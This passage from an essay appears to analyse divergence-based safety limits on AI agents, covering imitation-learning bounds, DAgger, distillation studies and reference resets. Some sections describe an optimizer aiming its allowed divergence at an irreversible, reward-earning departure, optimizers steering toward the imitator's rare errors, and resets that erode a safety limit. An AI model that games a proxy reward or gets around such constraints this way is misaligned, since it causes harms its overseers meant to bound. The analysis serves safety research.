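The recoverability constant $u$ is the largest extra cost that one departure can cause if the reference makes all later choices. For a reference that acts at random, we can define it as the largest difference in $C_t(s,a)$ between two actions in any state the agent reaches. The identity then gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\rho)\ \le\ u\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\rho)(s_t)\big].$$

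Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a bound of this kind for learners that imitate an expert.

With a total variation of 0.1 at each of 400 steps, the bound on the agent's extra cost is $40u$, where $u$ is the most that one departure can add. If the reference recovers at once, $u$ is at most 1 and the bound is at most 40. If the reference never recovers, $u$ can reach 400 and the bound 16,000. When the cost of each step is at most 1, the total for a run can't exceed 400, so the bound is useful only if $u$ is below 10.

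The drifting agent has exactly this total variation. Suppose each step to the right costs 1 and each step to the left costs nothing. Then $u=1$, because the reference's later steps cost the same on average from any position. The agent's extra cost is (0.6 − 0.5) × 400 = 40, which equals the bound, and its unusual final positions add no further cost.

Now suppose there is an edge at position 60, and every step after a fall carries a penalty of 1. The agent and its divergence are the same as before, but the agent now spends on average a little over 100 of the 400 steps fallen, compared with about 0.2 for the reference. Near the edge, stepping over it leads to a total penalty dozens higher than stepping back, which makes the bound vacuous.

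The constant $u$ depends on the reference as well as the environment. If a car drifts toward the edge of its lane, an attentive driver steers back and loses almost nothing, while a reference that does nothing lets the car leave the road. Cutting out a corroded pipe is recoverable if the reference is a plumber, but not if it is a robot that can't solder. Ross and colleagues expect $u$ to be small when the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of states it would otherwise have been in.

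### Compounding errors in imitation

An imitator's own mistakes can take it to unfamiliar states, even if it isn't optimizing anything. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If a learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the expert's states and each step costs at most 1, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. This bound has the same form as the one above with $u=T$. On some tasks, the excess cost does grow quadratically with $T$.

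Ross and colleagues give an example, due to Kääriäinen, of a learner that predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. If the learner errs once in 1,000 predictions when given the correct previous item, it makes 0.4 mistakes on average over 400 items. If it has to use its own previous prediction instead, the example's formula gives about 63 mistakes, because one error makes every later prediction wrong until another error cancels it.

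Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the designers record the states and her actions.
2. The designers train a policy to imitate those actions.
3. They run the policy and record the states it reaches.
4. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each of those states.
5. The designers add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 3.
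6. After the last round, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also take some actions herself, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states. The extra cost is then at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the lowest error that any single policy could achieve over the states from all rounds. If $u$ stays constant, this bound grows linearly with the task length $T$. It requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

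Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person demonstrated the steering. With ordinary imitation, more laps of demonstration didn't help, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off.

In a second test, the expert was a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so an ordinary imitator that ended up against an obstacle often stayed stuck. DAgger's later rounds included those positions, and the policy learned to get free. On average, it traveled about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in each stage.

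The same procedure could correct a learned reference. The designer would run the optimized agent, ask demonstrators what they would do in the states it reached, and retrain the reference on their answers. The per-step safety argument would then rest on evidence from those states instead of extrapolation, though the answers would show only what people would do, not whether those actions would work.

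### Counting disagreements over whole runs

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary imitation needn't suffer from quadratic growth. They study training that maximizes the probability of the demonstrated actions, as language models do. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in a given state and is among the $|\Pi|$ policies that the learner considers. After $n$ demonstrated runs, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

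$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, a total reward of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 0.14, however long the task is.

The proof counts runs instead of steps. The learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever is acting. A run without a disagreement loses nothing, and any other run loses at most $R$. A longer demonstration also tests each candidate policy at more steps, which makes a wrong one easier to rule out.

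This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which takes the error per step as given. But it depends on the learner using the same parameters at every step. If each step needs a separately learned policy, the number of candidate policies grows with the length of the task, and the quadratic growth can return. Experts who act at random are harder to imitate, and the shortfall can then shrink only in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations.

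Foster and colleagues prove that labels in the learner's own states give no general advantage under these assumptions. The proofs also assume that one of the candidate policies matches the expert. They still expect such labels to help in practice. For example, an expert's first move may be complicated while the correction after a wrong move is simple. A learner with access to the expert can learn the correction and ignore the complicated first move. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

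Their analysis also helps with the trajectory-level safety argument, which needs to know how often a learned reference causes harm. If people cause some harm in a fraction $p$ of runs, the reference does so in at most

$$2p+\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

of its runs. This version covers experts who act at random. With a million candidate policies and a million demonstrated runs, the second term is about 3.4 in 100,000. Even if people never caused the harm, the guarantee would allow the reference to cause it that often, and an agent with a maximum ratio of $e$ to cause it in one run in 11,000. A large neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so for such a network this formula would give a weaker guarantee.

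### Departures that an optimizer chooses

The identity and the bound with $u$ hold for any policy, whether it departs from the reference by accident or on purpose. But an optimizer can choose its departures, so the worst ones matter much more.

Suppose an agent departs from its reference with probability 0.1 at each of 400 steps. Of 1,000 possible departures, 999 add a loss of 1 each, and the other can't be undone and adds a loss of 1 for every remaining step. If the agent picks departures at random, its expected extra loss is about 48, most of it from the 999 minor departures. If the irreversible departure earns proxy reward, an optimizer may put the whole 0.1 probability on it. The optimizer then makes that departure after about ten steps on average, and its expected extra loss is about 391. The total variation distance from the reference is 0.1 per step in both cases.

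A designer who estimated $u$ by sampling departures at random could easily miss the irreversible one. A sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of missing it, and the estimate would then be $u=1$.

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues also covers only an imitator acting alone. An optimizer kept close to that imitator can steer toward the rare runs where the imitator and the demonstrator differ, as the agents that learned to say nothing probably did. Limits on whole-run divergence still apply to the optimizer, but the average error on the imitator's own runs doesn't show how large the error is in the states the optimizer will reach.

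### Teachers that continue a student's text

For a language model, the state is mostly the text so far, so finding out what a reference would do in the agent's states takes little compute. Developers do this routinely in distillation, where they train a small "student" model to match a larger or better-trained "teacher". *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In off-policy distillation, both models read text from a fixed collection. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each position.

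A common training objective sums the KL divergence of the student from the teacher over the student's own text. By the sum rule, this is the trajectory-level divergence, with the teacher as the reference. The method therefore relies on the teacher giving good guidance on whatever text the student writes. Several studies from 2026 have tested whether it does.

In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had student models begin answers to problems from five mathematics competitions, cut each answer off partway, and had a teacher model finish it. In one pair, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was an untuned model of the same size. In the other, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the student had 1.5 billion parameters. The "adapted" teachers had been trained to finish the students' answers, with a reward for reaching the correct result.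 The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Share of the answer written by the student | Qwen teacher | Qwen, adapted | DeepSeek teacher | DeepSeek, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 54.4 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| 50% | 28.9 | 49.9 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| 90% | 22.4 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| All | 12.5 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 29.6 |

These are the hybrids from the proof of the identity, since the student makes the first choices and the teacher makes the rest. The original Qwen teacher's solve rate was 48.5 percentage points higher than its student's, and 32.1 of those points were lost in the first half of the student's answer. Testing the teacher only on answers it wrote from the start would not have revealed any of this loss.

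Zhang and colleagues did not have the teachers continue their own unfinished answers, so they caution that the results don't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effects of its length or how hard it is to continue. But with the same sampling settings, a teacher that stops partway through an answer and then continues it should be as accurate on average as one that writes the answer without stopping. The decline must therefore come from the student's text, possibly from its mistakes, length or unfamiliar style.

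The adapted teachers show that much of the damage was reversible. They continued the same unfinished answers, and at the 90% mark the adapted Qwen teacher solved more than twice as many as the original. But it had become 6.6 points worse at solving problems from the start, so a designer who made only that usual comparison would have chosen the original teacher, which recovered less well. Students trained by the adapted teachers also improved, from 31.5% to 35.3% with Qwen and from 30.2% to 33.2% with DeepSeek.

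Other studies find similar declines. In *O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the teacher solved 85.8% of a set of easier mathematics problems by itself, compared with 73.8% for the student. The teacher's accuracy fell the later it took over an answer from the student, while the student's rose the later it took over from the teacher. *O²PD* therefore uses the teacher's guidance only on the first 20% of each answer. Combined with a modified divergence measure, this improved average results by up to 5.3 points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

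*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when the student's answer was incorrect, the teacher became markedly less able to finish correctly as the student's text got longer. The method therefore trains on the whole answer when the student succeeds, but only on an early part when the student fails. This makes sense for mathematics, where a program can check the result afterward. A safety reference must also work in the failures, because its guidance matters most in those states.

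Mistakes in the earlier steps of a task may not be the only reason a teacher becomes less reliable. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) kept the teacher fixed and varied which model wrote those steps. Training worked best when the teacher had written them, and worse when a larger or stronger model had, so better work can apparently be unfamiliar to a teacher too. This evidence is indirect because the comparison measured the student's performance after training, not how well the teacher finished the tasks. The decline also isn't universal, since teachers remained reliable on steps written by students in tasks that involved searching for information and answering questions in several steps.

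*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a teacher's confidence did not consistently predict its reliability across the code and mathematics settings tested. All of these studies measure correct answers or task performance, not harm. Zhang and colleagues also point out that finishing an answer correctly is different from giving good probabilities for each token. A teacher's guidance could therefore be better or worse than these percentages suggest.

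### Moving the reference to the current policy

Developers can also deal with the agent's unfamiliar states by making the agent the new reference. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, did this at NVIDIA while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. As training went on, the KL penalty increasingly dominated the objective and the updates shrank. In one case, continuing with the same settings made programming scores drop sharply. In others, progress stopped and the KL divergence suddenly rose.

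At several such points, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer, which keeps track of past updates. Training stabilized again and scores kept rising. Over eight successive runs, the model improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in programming. Some of the runs also included other changes, such as longer answers or new data, so the resets were only one possible cause of the gains.

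Liu and colleagues used the penalty to stabilize training and keep the model's outputs varied, so it makes sense to move the reference along with the model. The penalty was not a safety limit. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so if a correct answer earned a reward of 1, that reward would outweigh the penalty for up to 10,000 nats of divergence.

Resets would quickly weaken a real safety limit. Suppose a designer caps the probability ratio between the policy and the current reference at $e$, then resets the reference to the new policy. After ten resets, the ratio against the original reference can be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and a harm that the original caused once in a million runs could occur in 2.2% of them. With a KL limit of 1 nat per stage, the same harm could rise to 9.5% of runs in the first stage, 68% in the second and 100% in the third.

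A reset does help with testing, because the new reference reaches the agent's states by itself and its test runs show what it does there. Suppose the designer will accept harm in one run in 1,000. With ten stages and only the original reference's record, she would need about 66 million harmless runs. If she tests the latest reference before the agent's next stage, about 8,200 are enough for that stage. But optimization has already shaped the latest reference, so it may no longer resemble people.

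### What limits correction

Correcting the reference changes the agent, and the changed agent reaches new states. In DAgger, this process tends to settle because each round trains the learner to act more like the expert. The process has no such tendency when the agent pursues a proxy reward. If demonstrators correct the reference in one set of unfamiliar states, the most rewarding departure from the reference may then lead to a different set.

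Distillation has a milder form of the same problem, since the student's text changes as it learns. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their students improved further after a second round, in which the teacher practiced on the newer student's text, although that round also gave both models more training. The survey describes SCOUT, which periodically retrains the teacher on the student's changing text, and Prep-OPD, which prepares the teacher once and then leaves it fixed. Prep-OPD is simpler, but its teacher has practiced only on text from an earlier version of the student.

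Labeling also takes time. In the racing game, 20 rounds of one lap each produced about 20,000 images to label, which is a little over an hour of driving at five decisions a second. That is manageable for a game, but it may not be for tasks where a single judgment takes an expert hours. Foster and colleagues note that access to the expert can be costly or infeasible in many applications. Teacher models make labels much cheaper, but their answers become less reliable in some of the states where designers need them.

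The racing game also put the kart back in the middle of the track whenever it fell off, so the learner could make all the mistakes it needed to learn from. Researchers can't collect examples of a real car leaving a mountain road this way. A demonstrator can say what she would do once the wheels have left the road, but checking whether it would work requires a simulator accurate enough to reproduce the skid.

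If the reference only writes text, a designer can test it in the dangerous state without actually reaching that state, by giving it an invented transcript and reading its reply. If the reference is an agent with tools, the test also needs a simulated world that matches the transcript and responds to what the reference does next. For example, if someone deletes the backups in the transcript, the simulated file system has to lack them too, or the test won't show whether the reference could restore the data.
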